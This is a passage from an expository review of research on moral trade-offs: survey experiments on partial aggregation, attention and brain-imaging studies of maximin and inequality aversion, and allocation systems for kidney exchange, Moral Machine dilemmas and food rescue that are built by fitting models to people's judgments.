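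Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked people where they stood. In their first experiment, 77 American users of Mechanical Turk read about a hospital manager who could afford one new operating room. It could treat ten patients a quarter with one condition, or more patients with a milder one. The participants stated how many milder cases would justify choosing the second room, or ticked a box for "no matter how high the number". This is the percentage who ticked the box:

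| More serious condition | Painful brain growth, not fatal | Chronic knee damage | Small cyst on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 68 | 82 | 94 |
| Painful brain growth | – | 56 | 82 |
| Chronic knee damage | – | – | 86 |

Only 3 per cent gave a number in all six comparisons, as a consistent believer in maxsum would. Another 39 per cent never gave one. The remaining 58 per cent, whom Kneer and Viehoff call partial aggregators, gave a number for some comparisons but not others.

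Participants probably ticked the box too readily. More than half said that no number of people with knee damage that hurts for an hour every day could outweigh ten people with constant headaches. Ticking a box is easier than inventing a figure, and it spares people from writing down a number at which they would let somebody die. The answers also don't distinguish "never" from "only for a number I can't imagine". A person with an ε of 10.95 would need more headaches than there are people on Earth, and would sensibly tick the box. But these problems don't easily explain the gradient in the table, where the box was least popular for the conditions closest in severity.

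Earlier surveys had similar results. Kneer and Viehoff count three in which about a third of people refused to trade and another in which over half did. But some of the surveys relied on small or unusual samples, such as economics undergraduates or philosophers. Others asked how many minor cures would provide "the same benefit" as averting ten deaths, which is a question about value. A person can think that a million cured headaches are worth more than a life and still think the doctor should save the life. Luptakova and Voorhoeve make several of these criticisms in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (2023). They add that public opinion matters in practice because a health policy needs some public acceptance to be legitimate, however good the theory behind it.

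### Partial aggregation as a model

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has turned the intermediate position into a rule. Everyone who stands to gain has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with, and the decider satisfies the largest total of claims that count. One way to write this for an option *j* is

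$$S_j = \sum_{i \text{ helped by } j} s_i \times [\,s_i \ge r\,m_j\,]$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of a person's claim, *m<sub>j</sub>* is the strongest claim on the other side, and *r* is a threshold. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If a dying person has a claim of 100, a severely impaired person 10.1 and a mildly impaired person 2, and *r* is 0.1, then ten severe impairments outweigh the death by 101 to 100. No number of mild impairments can outweigh it, because a claim of 2 is below the threshold of 10 and is not counted.

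The objection is that this leads to circular rankings. With these numbers, the rule ranks helping the ten severely impaired people above saving the dying one. It ranks helping 51 mildly impaired people above helping the ten, because a claim of 2 does count against one of 10.1, and the 51 claims total 102, against 101 for the ten. But it ranks saving the dying person above helping the 51. Whichever group the decider helps, the rule ranks helping another group higher.

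Kneer and Viehoff describe a stranger case from Patrick Tomlin. Group A begins with the dying person and group B with the ten severely impaired people, so the decider should save B. Then one mildly impaired person joins A and a billion join B. The mildly impaired person's claim in A is weighed against severe impairments, so it counts, and A's total rises to 102. The billion claims added to B are weighed against a death, so they don't count, and B's total stays at 101. The decider must now save A, although B has gained a billion people and A only one.

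The other rules described here give each option a score that depends only on what happens to the recipients, so they can never produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under partial aggregation, an option's score also depends on which other options are available. A researcher can still use the score in a softmax formula, but has to recalculate it for each set of options. A system that compared options two at a time could reach different answers depending on which pair it started with.

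Some defenders reply by matching claims in stages. The strongest claims on each side cancel out, then the next strongest, and weaker claims count again once no serious claim is left to oppose them. In Tomlin's case, this would let the billion mild impairments count again. But it also means that a doctor who can save only one of two dying people should choose the one whose rescue would also relieve someone else's headache.

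Kneer and Viehoff tested that implication with 109 people. In their scenario, a cobra has bitten two women, and Sally has antidote for only one. If she saves the second woman, she can also give the woman's husband an aspirin for a headache that will pass in half an hour. About 55 per cent said that Sally should flip a coin. When the husband would otherwise have a mild headache every week for the rest of his life, only 22 per cent chose the coin flip, and 67 per cent said that she should save the second woman and help her husband.

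A 2026 conference abstract, *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, reports the same pattern in larger samples. Among 309 people, 65 per cent chose the coin flip when the headache was passing and 37 per cent when it was chronic. In another study, a shift leader could send the only ambulance to one of two accidents, each with a driver who would become paraplegic without it. When a second person at one accident had a bruised ankle, about half of the participants wanted a coin flip. When the second person stood to lose a finger, about 60 per cent sent the ambulance there. When one of the drivers would lose the finger instead, nearly everyone sent it to him. Participants therefore gave the finger more weight when the loss fell on the driver than when it fell on a second person, even though the total harm was the same.

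The coin flips could mean that small benefits don't count next to a death, or that people value fair chances for their own sake and will give up a small benefit to provide them. The second reading fits the experiment described earlier, in which deciders evened out three people's chances of winning a prize. On that reading, the coin flips are also a weaker objection to the staged version of partial aggregation than Kneer and Viehoff suggest, because its defenders could add fair chances as a separate consideration.

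Voorhoeve justifies the threshold by what people may refuse to give up for others. A person may keep her legs even if losing them would save a stranger, so the loss of legs can be weighed against a death, but she may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. If ordinary intuitions worked this way, people's limits on self-sacrifice should predict which claims they ignore. In Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment, 66 per cent of 138 people said that no number of saved fingers could outweigh a life. Yet about 41 per cent of this group said that they had no duty to give up a finger to save somebody. The correlation between the two judgments was weak (0.16) and not significant. As Kneer and Viehoff say, this doesn't refute Voorhoeve, whose argument is about what is right, not what most people think.

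### Weighing soldiers against civilians

Researchers can also fit weights to choices about deaths, as they did with the Moral Machine data. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports 1,745 participants' judgments about a war that one country was certain to win. The country could keep fighting conventionally, which would kill soldiers, or bomb civilians to force an early surrender, or do some of each. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and each civilian sacrificed would save 1.5 soldiers, up to 4 million civilians. Each participant judged 21 such scenarios, then judged them again after a change in who had supported or volunteered for the war.

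Guzmán and colleagues fitted the average answers with the function

$$v = a^{1/\sigma}\,c^{\,1-1/\sigma} + (1-a)^{1/\sigma}\,s^{\,1-1/\sigma}$$

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* the number of soldiers saved, *a* the weight on civilians, and σ a measure of how readily people trade one for the other. This is the Atkinson family again, with ε = 1/σ and unequal weights. The estimates of σ were close to 2, so ε is about 0.5, roughly halfway between maxsum and the product rule. The weights, with what they imply for the scenario above, were:

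| Who was willing | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared (of 4 million) | Soldiers saved (of 6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

Maxsum requires sacrificing every civilian in all three cases. The fitted function's result, however, depends strongly on how many soldiers each sacrificed civilian saves. If that number were seven and neither side was willing, the share of soldiers saved under this function would be about 82 per cent instead of 49.

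The average combines several groups of participants. When neither side was willing, 64 per cent of participants compromised at least once, 17 per cent always minimised deaths, and 14 per cent never sacrificed a civilian. A σ of 2 therefore describes a mix of people, some of whom didn't respond to the exchange rate at all. Even so, between 71 and 78 per cent of individuals, depending on the version, never contradicted themselves over 21 scenarios. When participants were simulated with the same average answers but no stable ranking, at most 1 per cent were as consistent.

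The ε here isn't comparable with the others because it applies to numbers of lives in two groups, not to how well any one person fares, and because bombing civilians means killing them, not just failing to help. The need for unequal weights does carry over. A rule that treats recipients interchangeably can't explain why volunteering for a war should make a soldier's life count for less.

### What hypothetical answers can show

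Nobody can run these experiments for real, but for some purposes this is less of a drawback than it seems. Researchers who want to know whether people will donate to a hospital should observe whether they donate, but those who want to know what people think a health service should do need to measure considered opinions, and no later behaviour could show those opinions to be wrong.

It is hard to know whether participants have thought carefully about their answers. They lose nothing by refusing to trade lives for headaches, or by choosing the programme for the poor seven times in a row. Carelessness can easily move an estimate of ε from 11 to 29. The best safeguard is to compare cases that differ in only one feature. Carelessness can't easily explain why support for maximin fell from 82 to 28 per cent when the question concerned tastes instead of a need for vitamins, or why most of the coin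 flips disappeared when the headache was chronic.

Surveys could also show people what their answers imply. Robson and colleagues' median respondent never saw the screening programmes, so she doesn't know that her choices favour the targeted reminder, which produces 150 fewer years of healthy life per 100,000 people. If she saw those figures and still preferred that reminder, a health service would have a much better reason to use her parameter.

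## Attention and brain measurements during allocation choices

Someone who gives up part of the total to help the worst-off recipient usually also makes the outcome more equal, so we can't tell from her choice which of the two she wanted. The drink experiments had this problem, and having only two guests made it worse. With three recipients, the right pair of options can separate the motives. For example, payments of (5, 5, 14) and (4, 10, 10) both total 24. The first has the higher minimum, but the gaps between its payments add up to 18, compared with 12 for the second. Someone who cares only about the worst-off recipient will choose the first, while someone who only dislikes gaps will choose the second.

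Experiments often leave out pairs like this, and some researchers have looked for evidence in what people do before they choose. Someone using maximin needs only the lowest payment in each option, while someone comparing totals or gaps needs other payments too. Recording what people attend to might therefore distinguish strategies that lead to the same choice.

### People who choose differently attend to the same number

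In *Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice*, Kameda, Inukai and colleagues (2016) monitored participants' attention while they allocated money to other people as a third party and while they chose gambles for themselves. The lowest payment in an allocation corresponds to the worst outcome of a gamble.

People who maximised the lowest payment for others tended to avoid risky gambles, and people who chose the largest total tended to accept more risk for a higher expected gain. Whatever they chose, participants generally paid the most attention to the worst outcome in both the allocation and gambling tasks. Ueshima and Kameda (2021) report in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest* that this included people whose allocations minimised the variance.

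Adding up payments requires reading all of them, but not dwelling on the lowest. People who chose the largest total dwelt on it too, so they were probably doing something besides addition. They may have checked that nobody fell below some floor, or the lowest payment may have been the easiest way to tell the options apart. Neither explanation requires them to have given it extra weight in the final choice. In *From risk to fairness*, a commentary on the study, Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) conclude that these participants didn't ignore the worst-off but "appear to use this information differently". A researcher who estimated the quasi-maximin weight λ from attention alone would have given both groups a high value, although one of them chose by the total.

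Participants were also more likely to follow maximin when allocating money to others than when gambling for themselves. This fits the British survey in which most people were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Kappes and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious for others because they are unsure how others will experience a bad outcome. They also point out that maximin cost relatively little in these tasks. If it cost more, people might prove to be *prioritarians*, who give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is but don't give the worst-off absolute priority. The Atkinson family weights benefits this way at any positive, finite ε.

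### Following the cursor

Ueshima and Kameda tried to find out when the lowest payment starts to matter. In each of 48 problems, 36 students at the University of Tokyo chose between two allocations of money to three anonymous people. One problem, drawn at random, determined what the recipients were paid. For each option, the screen showed the lowest, middle and highest payments in yen, the total, and a figure labelled "Variance". This figure was the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of relative inequality that runs from 0, when everybody gets the same, to 1.

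The study recorded the path of the mouse cursor as participants moved it from the bottom of the screen to a button at the top left or top right. A straight path suggests that they favoured one side from the start, and a curved path suggests that they leaned towards the other side for a while. All ten numbers stayed visible, so the study doesn't show which ones people read.

One option in each problem had the larger total. The other had both the higher minimum and the lower Gini coefficient, and participants chose it 73.2 per cent of the time. This shows that they were willing to give up money for one of these advantages or both. To find out which, Ueshima and Kameda fitted quasi-maximin and the mean-minus-variance rule to the choices and compared them using a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability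 averaged over the parameter values the researchers thought plausible beforehand. The Bayes factor was 65.26 in favour of quasi-maximin.

That is strong evidence by the usual standards, but each of the 1,728 choices was on average only about 0.24 per cent more probable under quasi-maximin. The two models evidently made almost the same predictions, and the participants' fitted weights on the minimum and on the variance were correlated at 0.91. Participants also never saw the variance of the payments in yen, which the mean-minus-variance rule uses. Doubling every payment would quadruple this variance but leave the Gini coefficient they saw unchanged. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this formula for inequality aversion than against inequality aversion in general.

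Ueshima and Kameda divided each cursor movement into 101 equal steps and estimated how far the cursor's sideways position depended on the difference between the options' minimums and the difference between their Gini coefficients. The minimum began to shift the cursor towards the more equal option at step 29, and the Gini coefficient at about step 54. With an average response time of 1.97 seconds, these steps correspond to roughly 0.55 and 1.05 seconds. The minimum had the stronger effect for most of the movement, though not between steps 50 and 69.

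The evidence that the minimum influences the cursor earlier than equality does is weaker than it looks. Between about steps 30 and 40, a larger advantage in equality seemed to push the cursor away from the more equal option, which makes little sense as a preference. The differences in the minimum and in equality had a correlation of 0.49 across the problems, and when predictors overlap, a regression can overestimate the effect of one and show a spurious negative effect for the other. Ueshima and Kameda acknowledge this possibility, which affects the same part of the movement in which the minimum first seems to matter.

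Reading speed may also contribute, since people can compare two amounts of money at a glance but few are used to comparing Gini coefficients. A participant who disliked inequality might have ignored the coefficients and judged the gaps from the payments, in which case a higher minimum would have attracted her too. An early effect also isn't necessarily an intuitive one. Ueshima and Kameda cite an earlier study in which maximin preferences seemed less intuitive than egalitarian ones.

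### Taking meals from orphans

*The Right and the Good* (Hsu, Anen and Quartz, 2008) reported an experiment with higher stakes. Its 26 American volunteers read short biographies of 60 children at an orphanage in Uganda, then decided which children would lose meals set aside for them. Each group of three children started with the equivalent of 24 meals per child. On a screen, a ball rolled towards a lever that sent it either to one child or to the other two, and participants had 3.5 seconds to switch the lever. The experimenters donated a total of $2,279 to the orphanage, based on the participants' choices.

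Taking meals from one child always cost her more than either of the other two would have lost, but it never took more meals in total. Hsu and colleagues modelled this trade-off as

$$U = \text{total meals} - \alpha \times \text{Gini coefficient}$$

and fitted α with a softmax choice rule. For the group as a whole, they estimated it at 6.95, with a margin of 1.08. Their worked figures match Gini coefficients calculated from the meals taken, not from the meals left, and on that basis the estimate has a simple interpretation:

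| Meals taken | Total taken | Gini coefficient of losses | Worth of the more even split | Chose it over taking 23 from one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 from one child | 23 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 21 and 5 from two | 26 | 0.54 | 0.9 meals | 38% |
| 13 and 13 from two | 26 | 0.33 | 2.3 meals | 46% |

At α = 6.95, the average participant would take up to about 2.3 extra meals from the children to divide the loss equally. Here, dividing it equally meant taking three extra meals, and a majority took all the meals from one child instead. So the participants were averse to inequality, but only mildly. In a third of the 18 problems, both options took the same total, so dividing the loss required no extra meals.

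The Gini coefficient of the losses is 0.67 whether one child loses 23 meals and keeps 1 or loses 15 and keeps 9, so the model can't represent any special concern about a child who is left with almost nothing. The experiment couldn't have separated that concern from a dislike of inequality either, because in all 18 problems the more even option was also better for the worst-off child. By my calculation, the even options' reductions in the Gini coefficient and in the largest loss have a correlation of about 0.90.

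Hsu and colleagues scanned participants with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They linked activity in the putamen to the total number of meals, activity in the insula to inequality, and activity in an area around the caudate to the model's combined utility. The insula was more active when participants chose the more equal option, and the insula and caudate results varied with each person's α.

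The evidence for this last finding is thin. It rests on 24 usable scans and on values of α estimated from 18 choices each. Because the precision parameter was fixed at 1, a person's α partly reflects how consistently they chose. The correlations for the caudate, left insula and right insula were between −0.36 and −0.42. Hsu and colleagues describe the *p*-values (0.021, 0.044 and 0.023) as two-tailed, but a one-tailed test gives these values with 24 people. A two-tailed test would give about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.05.

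The insula is often active during unpleasant emotions, which suggests an emotional explanation. In Caltech's announcement of the study, Quartz says that people react emotionally to unfairness, and that this reaction steers them away from very unequal outcomes. But the paper's supplement says that brain scans can't establish whether these emotions cause people to favor the fairer option, and it proposes studying patients with brain lesions instead.

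### Seconds in cold water

Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, also used a ball and a lever, but with pain and with a larger group on one side. Sixty-eight participants in South Korea decided whether one person or a group of three or four would take a cold-pressor test, which means keeping a hand in painfully cold water. The one person always faced at least as many seconds as each group member, but never more than the group's total. Participants had taken a 20-second test themselves. Most believed the cover story that one of their decisions might be carried out, but nobody was harmed.

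On average, participants chose to harm the group 59 per cent of the time, which spared the one person but caused more pain overall. Some trials had a default that took effect unless the participant acted. Participants favoured the default only when it spared the one person, whereas people who object to actively causing harm should favour it in either case. Zoh and colleagues suggest that some classic findings should be re-examined. In dilemmas about killing one person to save five, the victim of the forbidden act is also the person who ends up worst off, so a refusal to kill may reflect concern for the worst-off as well as a rule against killing.

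Their best model compares the two options like this:

$$U_{\text{one}} - U_{\text{group}} = (1-\alpha)\,(N C_{\text{group}} - C_{\text{one}}) - \alpha\,(C_{\text{one}} - C_{\text{group}} + \varphi)$$

*C* is the number of seconds per person and *N* is the size of the group. (The paper's text describes this difference the wrong way round, but the formula is consistent with its softmax rule.) Without φ, this is quasi-maximin applied to harms, with α in place of λ. With a negative φ, the one person can bear some extra seconds before they count against that option.

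The fit was hierarchical, like the model of Moral Machine answers described earlier. The group-level values were 0.95 for α and about −10 seconds for φ. Fixing α at 1 greatly reduced the model's estimated accuracy on new choices, so people did take the total into account. Removing φ also reduced the estimated accuracy, but by less.

A rate of 59 per cent seems inconsistent with an α of 0.95, which suggests near-total concern for the worst-off person. Wide variation in φ between people explains part of the discrepancy. The next table shows the formula's recommendation when each of three group members faces 60 seconds, first at the group-level φ and then for an imaginary participant with the same α and a φ of −60.

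| Seconds for the one person | Extra total if the group is harmed | Harmed at φ = −10 | Harmed at φ = −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 110 | The one | The one |
| 80 | 100 | The group | The one |
| 120 | 60 | The group | The one |
| 150 | 30 | The group | The group |

The imaginary participant minimises total harm in three of the four cases, yet her α would count as strongly Rawlsian. The 0.95 is therefore misleading when quoted without the threshold.

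Zoh and colleagues call φ "agreeability" and interpret it as the extra harm that a person thinks one individual could reasonably be asked to accept. Mathematically, φ is a constant bias towards one option, regardless of the number of seconds. A participant who wanted to hurt as few people as possible would show much the same bias. The better fit shows that participants have this bias, but their reasons for it could be quite different from the ones in the theory.

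This design can't separate maximin from inequality aversion either. If people who are spared have zero harm, the gaps in harm between people add up to *N* times *C*<sub>one</sub> when the one person is harmed and *N* times *C*<sub>group</sub> when the group is. The option with the smaller maximum harm therefore always has the smaller total gap, and for a given group size the difference in total gap between the options is exactly proportional to the difference in maximum harm.

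### From a brain region to a decision rule

Zoh and colleagues had usable scans for 52 participants. The right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, responded more strongly the more the one person's harm exceeded each group member's. Kameda and colleagues had linked the same region to concern for the lowest payment. Because earlier studies associate this region with taking other people's perspectives, both teams infer that participants were imagining themselves in the worst-off person's place.

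This inference isn't safe, because the region also responds when something unexpected catches a person's attention, as an unusually large harm to one individual might. Kappes and colleagues add that the scans can't show whether the same neurons process allocations and gambles, since each measurement averages over many cells.

The caudate has a different role in each of three of these studies. In the orphan study, activity around it followed the combined utility of the chosen option. Kameda and colleagues found that it communicated with the temporoparietal junction during choices, more strongly for allocations than for gambles. In the study by Zoh and colleagues, participants with similar values of φ had similar responses in the caudate and cingulate gyrus to the worst-off person's harm. These findings fit the caudate's general role in valuing options, but they don't show which formula describes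 the value. If the values from two formulas rise and fall together across the trials, brain activity that follows one will also follow the other.

Researchers could solve that problem with better options, but not with better scanners. If participants had to choose between (5, 5, 14) and (4, 10, 10), their choices alone would show which motive was stronger, and a scan might help explain how they decided.

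## Decision systems built from people's judgments

Group recommenders and health agencies usually choose a formula first, then apply it to people's ratings or years of life. A few research teams have instead asked people to judge cases, fitted a model to the answers, and used the model to decide new cases. Most of these systems divide kidneys, food or money rather than choose one drink for everybody. But each complete division counts as an option, and the builders still have to turn many people's judgments into a single choice.

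### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor they can't use, often because their blood types are incompatible. If each of two patients can use the other's donor, they swap donors. Exchanges look for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often several sets produce the same number. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with type B have type A donors. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

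Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke such ties with survey answers. They first asked 100 Mechanical Turk users which patient attributes a policy should consider. The most common answers were age (which the instructions had given as an example), health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers turned these into eight patient profiles. For each of the 28 possible pairs of profiles, another 289 people chose which patient should get the only available kidney.

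To convert the answers into weights, the team used the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options, with log *p* as the score and a precision of 1. The fitted weights were:

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Skin cancer in remission | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
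| 30 | 1 a month | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those that achieve that number. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they hadn't asked anybody whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones.

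In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. But the weights made a match nearly twice as likely for patients with the top profile as for those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

The survey respondents never saw this result. They judged one kidney at a time, but in an exchange the same 70-year-old can lose one tie after another. Participants who served several rounds of drinks mostly helped the guest who was worse off over the whole evening. This suggests that people might want to compensate a patient who keeps losing, which fixed weights don't allow.

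*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) objects that the weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more a transplant for that patient is worth. If nine people in ten prefer the younger of two patients, that patient's weight is nine times the other's, even if everybody thinks the difference in value is slight. To test how much this matters, Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and found that the matches hardly changed.

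The size of the weights can still matter in principle. Suppose an exchange can save either one patient with the best profile and one with the worst, or two patients with the second-best profile. The first pair has the higher total under the fitted weights (1.003 to 0.472), but the second pair has the higher total under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). Choices like this, between equal numbers of patients, probably decided few matches in the simulations.

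Noothigattu and colleagues also point out that the kidney system involves no voting. In this case, however, a vote would have produced the same ranking. When everybody compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry weights rank the profiles by the number of comparisons they won. A Borda count gives the same order if each respondent's answers form a consistent ranking, because a profile's Borda score from each respondent is the number of other profiles it beats.

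### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system for Moral Machine dilemmas that has to go beyond the cases people judged, because there are far too many possible dilemmas to ask about each one. The data contain 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

The researchers described each possible outcome with 23 features, including the numbers of pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then fitted a separate set of weights β<sub>i</sub> to each voter. The probability that voter *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

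$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one that the softmax rule gives for two options. A car has no time to consult over a million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged all the weights in advance to make a single model.

Once there is only one model of this kind, all the common voting rules provably accept the outcome with the highest average utility. The finished system therefore adds up the voters' fitted utilities and picks the outcome with the largest total, without holding a vote. This is maxsum with the voters' judgments in place of the recipients' utilities.

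Noothigattu and colleagues checked what averaging loses by comparing the system's choices with a Borda vote among rankings sampled from the individual models. Across 3,000 dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This is good evidence that averaging was a reasonable shortcut. But both methods used the same individual models, so the test doesn't measure how well those models represented the voters.

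There are reasons to doubt that they did. In simulations with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, choices based on the fitted models matched choices based on the voters' true weights only 74.6 per cent of the time. The real voters gave about half as many answers, and 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. If a model can predict all of a voter's answers correctly, larger weights keep improving the fit, so unless something else limits their size, it depends on where the optimiser stops. Voters with larger weights then have more influence on the average.

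### Three managers who disagree

In the hotel drinks example, averaging and voting can lead to different choices. Suppose three managers have to agree on either drink 2 or drink 3 for A and B, and each follows quasi-maximin with a different weight λ on the worse-off guest.

| | λ | Score of drink 2 | Score of drink 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 7.3 | Drink 2 |
| Manager 2 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 7.3 | Drink 2 |
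| Manager 3 | 0 | 13 | 15 | Drink 3 |
| Average of the three | 0.47 | 9.3 | 9.9 | Drink 3 |

If the system counts the choice of each manager's model as one vote, drink 2 wins by two to one. If it averages the managers' weights, it serves drink 3, because manager 3 strongly prefers drink 3 and the others only slightly prefer drink 2. A single model fitted to all their past choices would probably also have a λ between the managers' own values, but the exact value would depend on the tables they had judged.

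Averaging has the advantage of counting how strongly people feel, but only if their scores are comparable. Suppose the system fits each manager's weights without a separate precision parameter, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for their voters. If managers 1 and 2 answered so consistently that their fitted weights were more than ten times as large, the average would switch to drink 2, even though no manager had changed their mind about any drink.

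Voting avoids this problem, but the result of a Borda vote can depend on options that nobody ranks first. Suppose drinks 1 and 4 are back on the menu, managers 1 and 2 rank the drinks 2, 3, 4, 1, and manager 3 ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, drinks 2 and 3 tie on 7 points. Drink 2 would win if drink 4, which nobody ranks first, were removed. Noothigattu and colleagues consider it important that a system's choices don't shift in this way, and they prove that Borda voting on their averaged model prevents such shifts.

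A third design chooses between people's views at random. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses the kidney survey to estimate how preferences vary across the population, then draws a set of patient weights from that distribution during matching. Applied to the three managers, this design would choose drink 2 about two thirds of the time. Minority views have some effect over many decisions, but the outcome of any single tie depends partly on luck, which may be hard to explain to a patient.

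### Models that vote on food deliveries

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made the most detailed attempt to model each person's judgments separately, in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens and sends volunteers to deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations were receiving 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly without making volunteers drive much further.

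Over a year, the researchers built 23 models for donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Participants first judged 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The team fitted the same kind of model as Noothigattu and colleagues. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rule, and 13 then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the team could retrain their fitted models. Fifteen people later compared their fitted model with their own rule, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better represented them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

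For each donation, every model ranks all eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda vote. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more say. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. There were only three staff models, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with about 3 for each recipient organisation or volunteer and just under 2 for each donor. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with an explanation of their scores, and makes the final choice.

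Lee and colleagues tested the system by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018:

| | Staff decisions | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

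The system spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the evenness alone isn't remarkable, but achieving it with shorter trips is more impressive.

However, a replay can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the deliveries or whether the organisations could have used the food. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but the dispatchers may have known of other obstacles. It's also unclear how much the vote contributed. The staff's choices were uneven partly because of convenience and because they remembered some organisations more easily than others, so almost any rule that considered every organisation might have done better. The replay didn't include a pooled model or a simple scoring rule. A comparison with either would have shown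 whether 23 separate models were worth a year of interviews.

The interviews had other benefits. Staff found that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short trips, but only some did. Most participants trusted the charity more after taking part, but one volunteer trusted it less because the staff models gave little weight to poverty and food access. The food pantries' clients, who eat the donations, had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

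### When people change their answers

These systems are all built on the assumption that a person's answers reveal a fairly stable view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult.

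This inconsistency in people's answers limits how accurate any model of one person can be. In the food study, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of new answers across 14 people. Half of the models reached at least 90 per cent, which may be near the limit if those participants changed their answers as often as the kidney respondents did. But one volunteer's model predicted only 56 per cent, barely better than chance, and that volunteer chose the hand-written rule, which predicted 80 per cent.

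The builders' main reply is that much of the noise cancels out when a system combines many people's judgments. This is a good reply for random changes of mind. If every respondent in the kidney survey had the same chance of giving the wrong answer to each question, all the percentages would move towards 50, but the order of the profiles would stay the same. However, combining more people's judgments doesn't remove errors they share, such as those caused by how a question is put.

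In the food study, for example, one member of staff wrote a rule that favoured poor areas but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations. She said that she thought about daily operations when comparing pairs and about ideals when writing a rule. She chose the fitted model, but neither answer was a mistake that more data would correct. A recipient's representative kept his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow principles, not reactions to individual cases.

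Simple formulas may also misrepresent how people reason. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they decided which patient should get a kidney. People used various shortcuts, some changed their opinions, and some weren't confident in their answers. A weighted sum of attributes can match many of these choices without following the same reasoning, so it may predict the wrong choice when patients are unusual.

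The food study shows signs of this too. Participants often wrote rules with steps, where a feature might count only above some level, but the fitted models gave every extra unit the same weight. Some people rejected their fitted model because it had learned a preference they didn't hold, such as one for larger organisations. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear models were more accurate. More flexible models usually need far more than a hundred or so answers, so this result doesn't mean that people think linearly.

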